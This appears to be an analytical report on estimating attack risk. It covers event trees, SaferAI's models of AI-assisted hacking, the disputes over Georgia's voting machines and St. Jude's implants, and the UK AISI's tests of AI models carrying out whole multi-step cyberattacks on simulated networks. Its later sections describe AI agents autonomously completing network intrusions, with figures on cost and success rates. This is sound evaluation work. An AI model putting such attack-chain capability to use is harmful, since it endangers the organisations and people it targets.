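The storm's timing did not depend on the fire pump's maintenance, but a saboteur with the schedule might have waited until the pump was out. WASH-1400 left sabotage out of its calculations, and Lewis and colleagues approved, since nobody could estimate its probability with any confidence. They thought the analysis still had some use for security, because thick walls and backup cooling also make a plant harder to sabotage, and WASH-1400 had concluded that the worst sabotage should be no worse than the worst accident. An analyst can sometimes put an upper limit on the damage from an attack without knowing how likely the attack is.

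The US Department of Homeland Security was more ambitious in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, which used event trees for the whole attack, including the terrorists' own decisions. Experts estimated the chance that terrorists would choose a particular pathogen or target, and the trees used these estimates as an engineer's tree uses the chance that a pump fails.

In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council rejected event trees on their own as a way to assess bioterrorism risk, because terrorists adapt their choices to what the defender does. It wanted the Department of Homeland Security to use models in which the terrorists make decisions. The committee did not object to using expert judgment.

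In 2010, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, who included a department official and outside advisers, defended the use of probability. They argued that event trees were still useful because a defender who does not know what terrorists will do can express that uncertainty as a probability. They also thought that no single method was likely to be enough to assess terrorism risk.

Gregory Parnell, who had chaired the committee, made the opposite case in the same year with Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley. In their model, the defender first decides what to spend money on. The attacker sees those decisions and picks the most damaging option, and then the defender responds. Chance still determines whether the attack works and how much harm it does. Parnell, Smith and Moxley used the model to show that treating the attacker's choice as a chance event can change which risks rank highest. They used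 made-up figures, so they showed that this can happen but not how often it does.

The museum can show how the ranking changes. Suppose it now owns a painting and a manuscript as well as the gold coin, and an analyst estimates the following:

| Object | Chance that a thief goes for it | Chance of success | Value | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 60% | 20% | $1 million | $120,000 |
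| Painting | 30% | 10% | $3 million | $90,000 |
| Manuscript | 10% | 50% | $1.6 million | $80,000 |

The analyst ranks the coin first and the manuscript last, and puts the museum's total expected loss at $290,000 per attempt. But a thief who knew the success rates and values would choose the manuscript, which offers an average return of $800,000, compared with $300,000 for the painting and $200,000 for the coin. If thieves are that well informed, the lowest-ranked risk is the only one that matters, and the expected loss is $800,000 per attempt. The analyst's total can never exceed that figure, because it is an average of the three options and the thief takes the best one.

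The difference also affects what the museum should buy. Suppose it can afford one better display case that cuts the chance of a successful theft to 5 percent. According to the analyst's table, the case saves $90,000 if used for the coin and $72,000 if used for the manuscript, so the museum buys it for the coin. That purchase saves nothing against the informed thief, while putting the manuscript in the case would save $500,000, because the thief's best remaining option would be the painting.

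This is a strong argument against holding the attacker's choices fixed while comparing defences, but a weaker one against assigning them probabilities at all. The coin may be the only item most thieves know about, because it is on the museum's posters, and if so the analyst's 60 percent could be close to the truth. A model in which the attacker always makes the best choice also needs doubtful inputs, because somebody has to decide what the attacker wants and knows. The department's advisers were right that a probability can describe a defender's ignorance, but the defender has to estimate that probability again whenever the defences change.

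### SaferAI's nine models

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published the most detailed attempt so far to apply these methods to AI-assisted hacking. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) aimed to estimate uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. They measured it by the extra damage attackers would cause in a year.

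The team began with nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The scenarios range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to attacks by the best national spy agencies. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, an attack that floods a service with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The team preferred common and realistic attacks where it expected AI to make a difference.

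For each scenario, the model estimates annual damage by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2 percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000, so the annual damage is $20 million. If AI raised every factor by 20 percent, the annual damage would slightly more than double, because the increases multiply.

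To estimate each attack's chance of success, the team broke it into steps that must all succeed, using some or all of the 14 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. The team then used public statistics and case studies to estimate a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. One outside expert checked each model.

Murray and colleagues then used two benchmarks to connect these factors to something measurable about an AI system. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises that each test one or a few skills. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid researchers to find. Experts worked with a selection of tasks, ordered by difficulty. For each one, they assumed that an AI system could do everything up to that task, and then estimated each factor in the model.

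Nine of the 43 human experts invited to a Delphi study did this for ransomware against small companies. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 such estimates per round for a single scenario.

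That was too much work to repeat eight times. For the other scenarios, the team gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five imaginary experts and asked it to answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

Finally, a computer drew values at random from one expert's ranges, multiplied them to get a year's damage, and repeated this many times across all the experts. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible results instead of a single figure. Each draw took all its values from the same expert so that a pessimist's answers weren't offset by an optimist's.

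In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. The team defined "best" by the top benchmark scores it used in autumn 2025, which were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, as a later section describes. The team also modelled a system that could complete every task in both benchmarks, and the estimated risks were significantly higher still.

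The two exceptions were espionage by top spy agencies and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools could hinder or mislead skilled attackers, which is possible, but Murray and colleagues found another cause. The baseline estimates often had a long tail of very bad outcomes, which pulled up the average. The simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average even when their best guess had hardly changed. The apparent drop in risk may therefore be partly due to how the AI model filled in the form.

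Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario, which gives some idea of how far to trust the simulated ones. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were sometimes 70 percent lower. Once the factors were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Agreement with the humans would not prove that either group was right. One human expert estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

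The reliability of such models depends most on how they treat dependence between steps. The formula at the start of this report requires the probability of each step to assume that all earlier steps have succeeded. Murray and colleagues asked their experts to assume only that the *previous* step had succeeded. They argue that this is equivalent, because an attack fails if any step fails. But that is true only if success at one step proves success at all earlier steps, which may not be the case here because they also say that their steps need not follow the order of the attack.

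The previous section's mix of attackers, with one expert (95 percent at any obstacle) to nine others (45 percent), shows how much this could matter. The chance that a random attacker gets past ten obstacles depends on what the analyst assumes at each one:

| Assumption at each obstacle | Chance of getting past all ten |
|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier obstacles | 0.1% |
| The attacker got past the previous obstacle | 0.2% |
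| The attacker got past every earlier obstacle | 6.0% |

Estimating each step's probability given only the previous step barely improves on assuming independence, because getting past a single obstacle is weak evidence that an attacker is an expert. The error in SaferAI's models is probably much smaller than this, because each scenario specifies how skilled the attackers are and the benchmark score accounts for the help that AI gives at several steps at once. Some of the experts may also have imagined an attacker who had got past every earlier step, as they should, but the published numbers don't show how many did.

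Murray and colleagues list other simplifications. In their models, a step either works or fails, so a clumsy break-in that succeeds but alerts the defenders counts as a success. If an attacker has to move between machines five times, the expert estimates one overall chance for all five. The models leave out the alternative routes that an attack tree would show, as well as defenders who respond to AI with better defences. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can get round any safeguards on the AI system.

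The method is least useful for an attack that has never happened. If nobody currently attempts it, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero. Someone would have to choose a starting number with no record to base it on. Murray and colleagues say that justifying such a number is a different problem from estimating a change in existing attacks, and that wholly new kinds of attack need another approach.

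They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the models to compare risks and set priorities. Lewis and colleagues gave the NRC similar advice in 1978, but following it is riskier here. Comparisons between reactor accidents can draw on years of valve and pump records, while comparisons between SaferAI's scenarios depend mostly on simulated experts whose errors vary from one factor to another. An attacker's choices can also change the order of the risks, as the museum's manuscript shows.

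### The case against a number

Downes and Hobbs, whose criticism of event trees the previous section described, go further and argue that no meaningful number exists when expert estimates of nuclear terrorism are nine orders of magnitude apart. The estimates cover different periods, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. At least some of the experts must be badly wrong, and a decision-maker shouldn't treat any one of their figures as a measurement.

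Some estimates can still be useful. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of betting odds on horse races, which are subjective probabilities but match the results remarkably well in the long run. Bettors, however, have thousands of results to learn from. Bunn estimated a 3.4 percent chance of a nuclear attack by terrorists each year. If another analyst thought the chance was practically zero, it would take about 87 years without an attack before the evidence favoured the second estimate by 20 to 1. For the rarest attacks, Downes and Hobbs are right that experience will not settle the argument in time to be useful.

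SaferAI's best reply is that numbers make mistakes easier to find. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, while a forecast of ten times more damage is easy to check against the following years' losses. This argument is good when applied to phishing and ransomware, which cause losses every year. It is much weaker for a single catastrophic attack, because years of data will probably contain no example of one.

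In a 2023 report on analysing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, the National Academies took a more practical position and favoured narrower questions over a single overall probability. The dispute about air conditioners and the power grid shows why this helps. Nobody can say how likely such an attack is in the next ten years, but Huang and colleagues could estimate how large a jump in demand their grid would survive, and an engineer can use that estimate without knowing anything about the attackers.

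Lewis and colleagues had recommended something similar where data were scarce. They wrote that analysts should still draw the trees to see how an accident could develop, but should not feel pressed to put numbers on what they could not quantify, beyond upper and lower limits. Such limits are often easy to find, even for an analyst who doesn't know how the steps depend on one another.

Suppose that 100 thieves try to rob the museum, and that each of the four steps, under the conditions of the real night, would stop ten of them. 90 thieves succeed if every step would stop the same ten, and 60 succeed if each step would stop a different ten. The chance of success is therefore between 60 and 90 percent, however much these groups overlap. With ten such steps, the upper limit is still 90 percent, but the lower limit falls to zero.

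## Why do experts who accept the same steps disagree about the chain?

Experts can agree that every step of an attack works and still disagree about whether anyone could carry out the whole attack. They may differ over who could get close enough to the target, how much damage one attempt would do, whether anybody would notice, or who would want to try. In disputes over Georgia's voting machines and one company's heart implants, both sides published enough for an outsider to see where they disagreed.

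### Georgia's voting machines

Since 2020, in-person voters in Georgia have made their choices on a touchscreen sold by Dominion Voting Systems. The machine prints a ballot that lists the choices in small text and encodes them in a QR code. A separate scanner counts the votes from the code, not the text.

In September 2020, a federal court allowed experts working for a group of voters suing the state to test one of the touchscreens. J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about 12 person-weeks on it. They also had a ballot scanner and the passwords poll workers use. According to Halderman (2023), they found flaws in nearly every part of the machine that an attacker could reach and built several working attacks. The most serious flaw would let someone with access to a county's central election computer spread vote-changing software to every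 touchscreen in the county. They filed their report under seal in July 2021, and the court released it in June 2023.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed the flaws. Its *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) lists nine of them and urges election officials to reduce the risk "as soon as possible". CISA added that an attacker would need access to a touchscreen, the central computer or files that officials load onto the machines. It also said that many of its recommended precautions were already typical practice where the machines were used. It had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in an election.

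Dominion's lawyers had meanwhile hired MITRE, the organisation that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE's team had neither a voting machine nor the researchers' attack programs, so its *Independent Technical Review* (2022) assumed that the attacks worked as described and assessed whether they could change the outcome of a Georgia election. It graded six attacks on difficulty, time, the chance of detection and the number of ballots affected, and judged all six "operationally infeasible".

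Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called the risks "theoretical and imaginary" in *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023) and said that the state's security measures dealt with all of them. His chief operating officer, Gabriel Sterling, made a better argument. He pointed out that clever people with three months of unrestricted access to any system in a laboratory can find ways to manipulate it, and said that Georgia's procedures would stop them in a real election. Laboratory access does remove obstacles that a real attacker would face, but how much that matters depends on whether an attacker could get similar access elsewhere.

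### Access, scale and detection

In early 2021, officials in Coffee County, Georgia, repeatedly let outsiders into the county's election office over a period of weeks. The outsiders were technicians whom allies of Donald Trump had hired after the 2020 election, as Groves (2026) recounts in *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*. They copied the voting software, which then circulated widely. The county's next election director wrote that his predecessor had kept the equipment in a room with a leaking roof and an unlocked outside door.

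MITRE's verdict assumed "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software, as a footnote to its summary stated. Halderman called this assumption ridiculous in light of the breach, and more than 25 security experts wrote to MITRE's chief executive asking him to retract the review. An appendix lists the safeguards MITRE assumed, which it adapted from CISA's recommendations. To support them, it cited mostly state laws, election rules and checklists, which are good evidence of what officials are supposed to do but not of what they did in Coffee County.

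The breach also affects several of MITRE's obstacles at once. MITRE graded 15 items for the attack through the central computer and rated nine of them low for feasibility. Several of the nine are forms of access, such as getting the software, a machine to practise on and the county's election files. A cooperative insider could supply all of these, much as the friend on the museum's staff helps with both the door and the sensor. Two more involve escaping notice, one at a county office and the other at Dominion's premises, but an attacker would need to manage only one of them.

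However, the breach does not complete the chain. The copied software would help someone prepare an attack, but they would still have to reach a central computer before a later election. Coffee is also just one of 159 counties. The break-in disproves the claim that access is strictly controlled everywhere, but it doesn't show how often an attacker could get in at the right time.

MITRE had the better argument about scale for five of the six attacks, which affect one machine or polling place at a time. Suppose a candidate leads by half a percentage point among 5 million voters, roughly Georgia's turnout in 2020. An attacker would have to switch about 12,500 votes to erase that lead. Georgia had about 32,000 touchscreens for 3.7 million in-person voters that year, or roughly 116 voters per machine. If the attacker switched 20 votes on each machine, they would have to tamper with 625 machines.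 A local race might require far fewer, but nobody is likely to steal a statewide election this way. The sixth attack, through the central computer, isn't limited to one location, and MITRE agreed that it could reach many machines.

The experts also disagreed about detection. If an attacker changes only the QR code, the printed text is still correct, so officials can find the fraud with a risk-limiting audit. In such an audit, they check a random sample of ballots by hand until a wrong result would be unlikely to escape notice. MITRE relied on these audits to catch five of the attacks. Halderman and Springall objected that Georgia required an audit of only one contest every two years.

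If the attacker changes both the code and the text, only the voters could notice, because every record an audit could check is wrong in the same way. In a mock election, Halderman and his students secretly changed one vote on every printed ballot, and only about 6 percent of the voters reported it. MITRE said it did not have enough information to judge whether this version of the attack could change an election, so its finding of "infeasible" doesn't cover the version that is hardest to detect. Raffensperger nevertheless wrote as if every risk had been dealt with.

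Halderman estimated that an attacker could overturn a close election with fewer than one complaint per polling place on average. His estimate holds if the attacker can reach the whole state. If 6 percent of 12,500 affected voters complained, officials would receive 750 complaints across 2,656 precincts. But an attacker who could reach only a tenth of the precincts would have to change ten times as many votes in each, which would produce nearly three complaints per precinct. An attacker with less access is easier to catch, so an analyst can't judge access and detection separately.

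| Link in the chain | What anyone had shown | What remained an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software can change votes on a touchscreen | Halderman and Springall did it in a laboratory, and CISA confirmed the flaws | Nothing important; MITRE accepted this |
| An attacker can obtain the software and practise | Outsiders copied it in one county | MITRE: that officials control access strictly |
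| An attacker can reach a central computer before an election | Outsiders reached one after an election | Halderman: that some county will fail at the wrong time. MITRE: that none will |
| The software spreads to enough machines | The method worked on the machine in the laboratory | That it would work across whole counties |
| Nobody notices in time | Few voters noticed in a mock election | Halderman: that real voters are no better. MITRE: that audits will catch changes to the code |

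### Georgia's machines after 2023

The court never decided who was right. Judge Amy Totenberg dismissed the voters' lawsuit on 31 March 2025, after a 17-day trial in 2024. She found that the voters had no standing to sue because they had not proved that problems with the voting system kept them from voting or having their votes counted. She therefore could not consider the merits, according to ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting*. She still had substantial concerns about the system, according to Georgia Recorder's *Federal judge dismisses lawsuit that challenged Georgia’s electronic voting machine system* (2025). The ruling is not evidence for or against the attack, though Raffensperger welcomed it as a vindication.

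Dominion, now called Liberty Vote, wrote new software in response to the findings, and a federal agency certified it in March 2023. Georgia decided it could not practically install the software before the 2024 election. Officials put the cost at $15 million, because technicians would have to update tens of thousands of touchscreens. That is a real difficulty, but the legislature had still not funded the work by August 2026, and Groves found that Georgia had installed none of Dominion's updates statewide since buying the system in 2019.

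Georgia's lawmakers had also banned QR codes on ballots starting in July 2026, then postponed the ban to January 2028. At the start of October 2026, a divided State Election Board voted to require the software update (WSB-TV, *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines*, 2026). Election officials said it was too late to make such changes before November. Groves (2026) reports in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* that there was still no indication that anyone had tampered with the machines during an election.

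Georgia has improved its audits much more than its software. After the November 2026 election, state officials announced that they had audited 20 contests and counted more than a million ballots by hand, with a 99.98 percent match to the reported results (Focal News, *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match*, 2026). The audit largely answers Halderman's complaint that the state audited too few contests. It is strong evidence that nobody changed the results of those contests through the QR codes alone, but it cannot rule out changes to both the codes and the printed text.

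A separate flaw in Dominion's scanners provided a partial test of the word "infeasible". In 2022, MITRE concluded that in most precincts a dishonest official could not work out how individual people had voted, partly because the official would have to copy a scanner's memory card unseen. The same year, Halderman's team disclosed a different route that relied on records the public could obtain. State officials mostly dismissed it as too convoluted for anyone to use.

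In August 2026, Max Springer, a Princeton researcher, announced that he had used an AI assistant to identify with fair certainty how more than 2,200 people in two counties had voted in the May primaries. Springer (2026), in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, notes that an existing software update fixes the flaw. Sterling replied that the matching still involved a fair amount of guessing, and the state told counties to withhold some of the records. The flaw cannot change votes, as ABC News' *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (2026) points out, so Springer's result does not show that anyone could steal an election. But the officials had relied on the attack being too much work, which was no longer true once an AI assistant could do it.

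### St. Jude's heart implants

On 25 August 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that hackers could attack pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical. The research came from MedSec, a security firm. Muddy Waters had bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, and MedSec would receive part of any profit. The shares fell about 5 percent that day.

The report described one attack that would make an implant malfunction and another that would drain its battery. Both involved the home transmitter that sends data from the implant to the patient's doctors. Muddy Waters and MedSec responsibly withheld the technical details, so outsiders could not simply repeat the tests.

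St. Jude called the report false and misleading. Muddy Waters had said that the battery attack could work from 50 feet away, but St. Jude replied that an implant inside a patient could communicate over only about seven feet. It said an attacker would have to stay that close for hundreds of hours while the patient hardly moved.

Five days after the report, a University of Michigan team that included Kevin Fu, a specialist in medical device security, challenged the evidence for the malfunction. Muddy Waters had pointed to error messages on a doctor's screen as a sign that an implant had crashed. The Michigan team produced the same messages with a properly working implant that wasn't connected to a heart. The team called the evidence inconclusive but did not say the report was false. This part of the dispute was technical because the published evidence did not establish that the step had worked.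 Halderman and MITRE had no technical disagreement of this kind.

St. Jude sued Muddy Waters and MedSec for defamation in September. Muddy Waters' lawyers then hired another security company, Bishop Fox, which reported in October that most of the claims were accurate. Bishop Fox had carried out attacks from ten feet away and thought better equipment would extend the range.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settled the main technical question on 9 January 2017 by confirming that someone who altered a home transmitter could use it to send commands to a patient's implant. Those commands could drain the battery or make the implant deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. The FDA knew of no patients harmed by such an attack, and it advised patients to keep using the transmitters because the health benefits outweighed the risk. St. Jude, which the healthcare company Abbott had bought a few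 days earlier, began sending the transmitters a software fix the same day.

The FDA confirmed only part of the original report. The error messages were still not good evidence of a crash, and the FDA's confirmation did not support Muddy Waters' suggestion that St. Jude might lose almost half its revenue for about two years. Muddy Waters had also said that a very large-scale attack was theoretically possible, but nobody had demonstrated one.

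In August 2017, the FDA approved a further update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. Patients had to visit a clinic for it, and the FDA estimated a 0.003 percent chance that the update would disable a device completely. That would be about 14 pacemakers if every patient had the update. The FDA advised against removing the implants, so it evidently thought the flaw was worth repairing but didn't justify surgery.

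| Link in the chain | What anyone had shown by the end of 2017 | What remained an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An altered transmitter can send harmful commands to an implant | Bishop Fox reported successful tests, and the FDA confirmed the flaw | Whether MedSec's error messages showed a crash |
| An attacker can get close enough for long enough | Bishop Fox's attacks worked from ten feet | Muddy Waters: that distance is a minor obstacle. St. Jude: that it makes the battery attack impractical |
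| The attack can reach many patients | Nobody had shown this | Muddy Waters: that it is possible in theory |
| Someone wants to harm a patient this way | No known case | That such a person exists and would not choose an easier method |

Scale matters less for pacemakers than it did for Georgia's voting machines, because an attack on one pacemaker could kill someone, while an attack on one voting machine will hardly ever change a statewide result. Most patients have no enemy who would go to such trouble, but a few have reason to worry. In 2007, when Dick Cheney was US vice president, his doctor had the wireless function of Cheney's defibrillator turned off for fear of an assassin. Cheney's doctor and a cardiologist with ordinary patients could agree about the flaw and still give different advice.

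### Who had a stake

| Party | Stake |
|---|---|
| Halderman and Springall | Experts for voters who wanted to stop Georgia using the machines for everyone |
| MITRE | Worked for Dominion's lawyers |
| Georgia's election officials | Ran the system and were defending it in court |
| CISA | Not a party to the lawsuit, but responsible for helping to protect elections |
| Muddy Waters and MedSec | Stood to profit if St. Jude's shares fell |
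| St. Jude | Its reputation, its share price and a $25 billion sale to Abbott |
| University of Michigan team | Fu had also co-founded a medical device security company |
| Bishop Fox | Worked for Muddy Waters' lawyers |
| FDA | Regulated the devices and had approved them |

Almost everyone had a stake, so until CISA and the FDA reported, an analyst who ignored interested parties would have had little to read. Muddy Waters had the most obvious financial motive, since it profited from bad news about St. Jude, but its claim was not the least accurate, and the FDA confirmed the central flaw. St. Jude's denial looked worse in April 2017, when the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter. FDA inspectors had found that St. Jude did not take proper account of the findings of an outside security assessment it commissioned in 2014.

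A party's interest matters most where nobody else can check its claim. CISA could examine Halderman and Springall's flaws, and the FDA could examine St. Jude's devices. But examining a voting machine could not have tested MITRE's assumption about access, which favoured its client. Halderman's warning of a "serious risk" that someone will use the flaws is also a judgment about future attackers, and it helped the side he worked for.

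Counting the experts on each side doesn't get around this. In Freedom to Tinker's *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure* (May 2023), 15 computer scientists called for the court to release Halderman and Springall's findings, but acknowledged that they had not read the report. They knew a great deal about when to publish flaws, so their signatures carry weight on that question. The signatures add nothing on whether an attacker could reach a county's central computer in the weeks before an election. Neither Halderman nor MITRE had tested that, although their conclusions depended on it more than on any other point.

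## What do tests of whole cyberattacks by AI show that tests of single skills do not?

Tests of whole attacks show whether an AI system can use the result of one step to start the next, and whether it can keep doing so for hours without losing track. Nobody could test a complete attack on a real Georgia election, but people who study hacking by AI can build an imitation company network and have a model attack it ten times. Since April 2026, several models have completed such attacks, and some have got into real systems. There is much less evidence about well-defended targets.

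### Single tasks and a 32-step network

Many tests of AI hacking use capture-the-flag tasks, which the solver completes by finding a hidden "flag". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has 96 such tasks, which test single skills at four levels of difficulty. The easiest are meant for someone like a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest, the expert-level tasks, usually require at least ten years' experience. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed such tasks 73 percent of the time.

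Each task supplies its own starting point and ends when the solver finds the flag, so twenty solved tasks are evidence about twenty separate steps. (SaferAI's risk models start from scores on tasks of this general kind.)

AISI built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defences, to see how a model performs when it has to link the steps of an attack. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The model starts with access to the network and has to obtain everything else itself, so a completed run is an end-to-end demonstration in a laboratory. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the attack, and later raised the estimate to 20.

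AISI's paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models that came out between August 2024 and February 2026. Each run had a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. None of the seven finished. In later tests, some did:

| Model | Budget (tokens) | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
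| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026 report) | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026 report) | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

The fair comparisons are between GPT-4o's 1.7 steps and 9.8, and between 16 and Mythos Preview's 22, because the token budgets behind 1.7 and 22 differ by a factor of ten. AISI found that the number of completed steps rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, with no sign of levelling off, and an attacker needs no skill to increase the budget. A run with the full 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

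The results for May come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also shows how much results can differ between the two kinds of test. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks in AISI's single-skill collection that would take a human expert eight hours or more. It did so on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. The newer version of the model, with a token limit forty times as high, failed to finish the 20-hour network in four runs out of ten.

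The network was harder than the long tasks, but the scores don't show why. The difficulty might lie in linking the steps, or one of the 32 steps might need a skill that the six tasks don't test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that when a run stalls, the model may be unable to do the next step or may have lost track of a long plan, and the record of how far it got looks the same either way.

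### What an average of 22 steps means

Three finished runs and an average of 22 steps, taken together, give a clue about where Mythos Preview got stuck in April. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other. For 30 percent of runs to finish, each step would have to succeed about 96.3 percent of the time, because 0.963^32 is 0.30. The chance of getting through at least one step would be 0.963, the chance of getting through at least two would be 0.963^2, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the average number of steps:

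0.963 + 0.963^2 + 0.963^3 + … + 0.963^32 ≈ 18

The model completed an average of 22 steps across ten runs. The three finished runs account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the seven unfinished runs averaged nearly 18 each. If every step had been equally hard, the unfinished runs would have averaged about 12.

The failures therefore seem to cluster well into the attack. A single hard step could explain this, though other patterns would fit too. If the 21st step worked 41 percent of the time and every other step 99 percent, 30 percent of runs would finish and the average run would complete about 22 steps. AISI's estimates of human effort also suggest that the later steps are harder. The best run in the original paper covered 22 steps, which would take an expert only 6 of the 14 hours estimated for the whole attack. That is about 16 minutes a step, compared with 48 minutes for each of the remaining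 ten.

When failures cluster at a few steps, the next model's completion rate is harder to predict. If every step were equally hard, a model would have to raise its success rate at each one from 96 to 99 percent to lift its completion rate from 30 to 72 percent. If most failures happen at a single step, the model only has to get better at that step, and its completion rate can jump from one version to the next with little warning in the average success rate per step.

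Ten runs are too few to settle any of this. If the steps were equal, seven unfinished runs would still get this far about 6 percent of the time. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate of 7 to 65 percent, and six in ten with a rate of 26 to 88 percent, so those two results alone don't establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better. Better evidence is that the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version never finished it.

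Success rates also depend on the token budget. A model that fails at a step can usually try again until the run's tokens run out, so its chance of passing a step is its chance of passing within that budget. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do even better with a larger budget.

### When the two kinds of test disagree

Models that perform similarly on single tasks can perform quite differently when attacking a network. In July 2026 AISI compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models from American companies. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5 on single tasks. But on The Last Ones, a test network, it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was never among the strongest models for hacking. GLM-5.2, also Chinese, was four months behind the leaders on single tasks and almost seven months behind on the network.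 AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has only a few test networks.

An analyst who had only the single-task scores would have overrated both models, but such scores can also lead an analyst to underrate a model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of a newer Chinese model by AISI and its American counterpart. One part measured how well models turn software flaws into working exploits. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none, as The Decoder reported. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

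Kimi K3's one success suggests that attackers don't always need the hardest single skill. An intruder can often get through a weakly defended network by using stolen passwords and insecure settings, without writing a sophisticated exploit.

Comparisons between tests also go wrong when the scores measure different things. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single-skill challenges "at least once" and had an average success rate of 59 percent in multi-step scenarios. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, because a model that succeeds one time in five will solve a task at least once in ten tries 89 percent of the time.

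### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones contains weaknesses that its designers left on purpose and arranged into a route, so they knew a complete attack existed. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can follow a long attack chain, but it doesn't test whether a model can find one that nobody knows about.

AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, had no such route. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with much stronger security controls. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs it completed and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had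 released in July, failed every time.

Many headlines said GPT-6.2 Astra took about five hours, but that was its fastest run. In the body of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Twelve successes out of twelve are much more informative than three out of ten, because they would be unlikely if the true success rate on this network were below about 78 percent. Experts had reviewed the network for weaknesses, so presumably nobody knew of a complete attack on it when the tests began, and any attack tree the builders had drawn would have lacked the branch that worked. The models found this unknown chain and demonstrated it within a day or two. AISI describes them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had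 not seen in its ranges before.

The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra also fits the idea of a bottleneck. In Irregular's multi-step scenarios, Astra averaged 59 percent, up from Sol's 27 percent. On Zero Energy, Astra succeeded in every attempt, while Sol never did. AISI added that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

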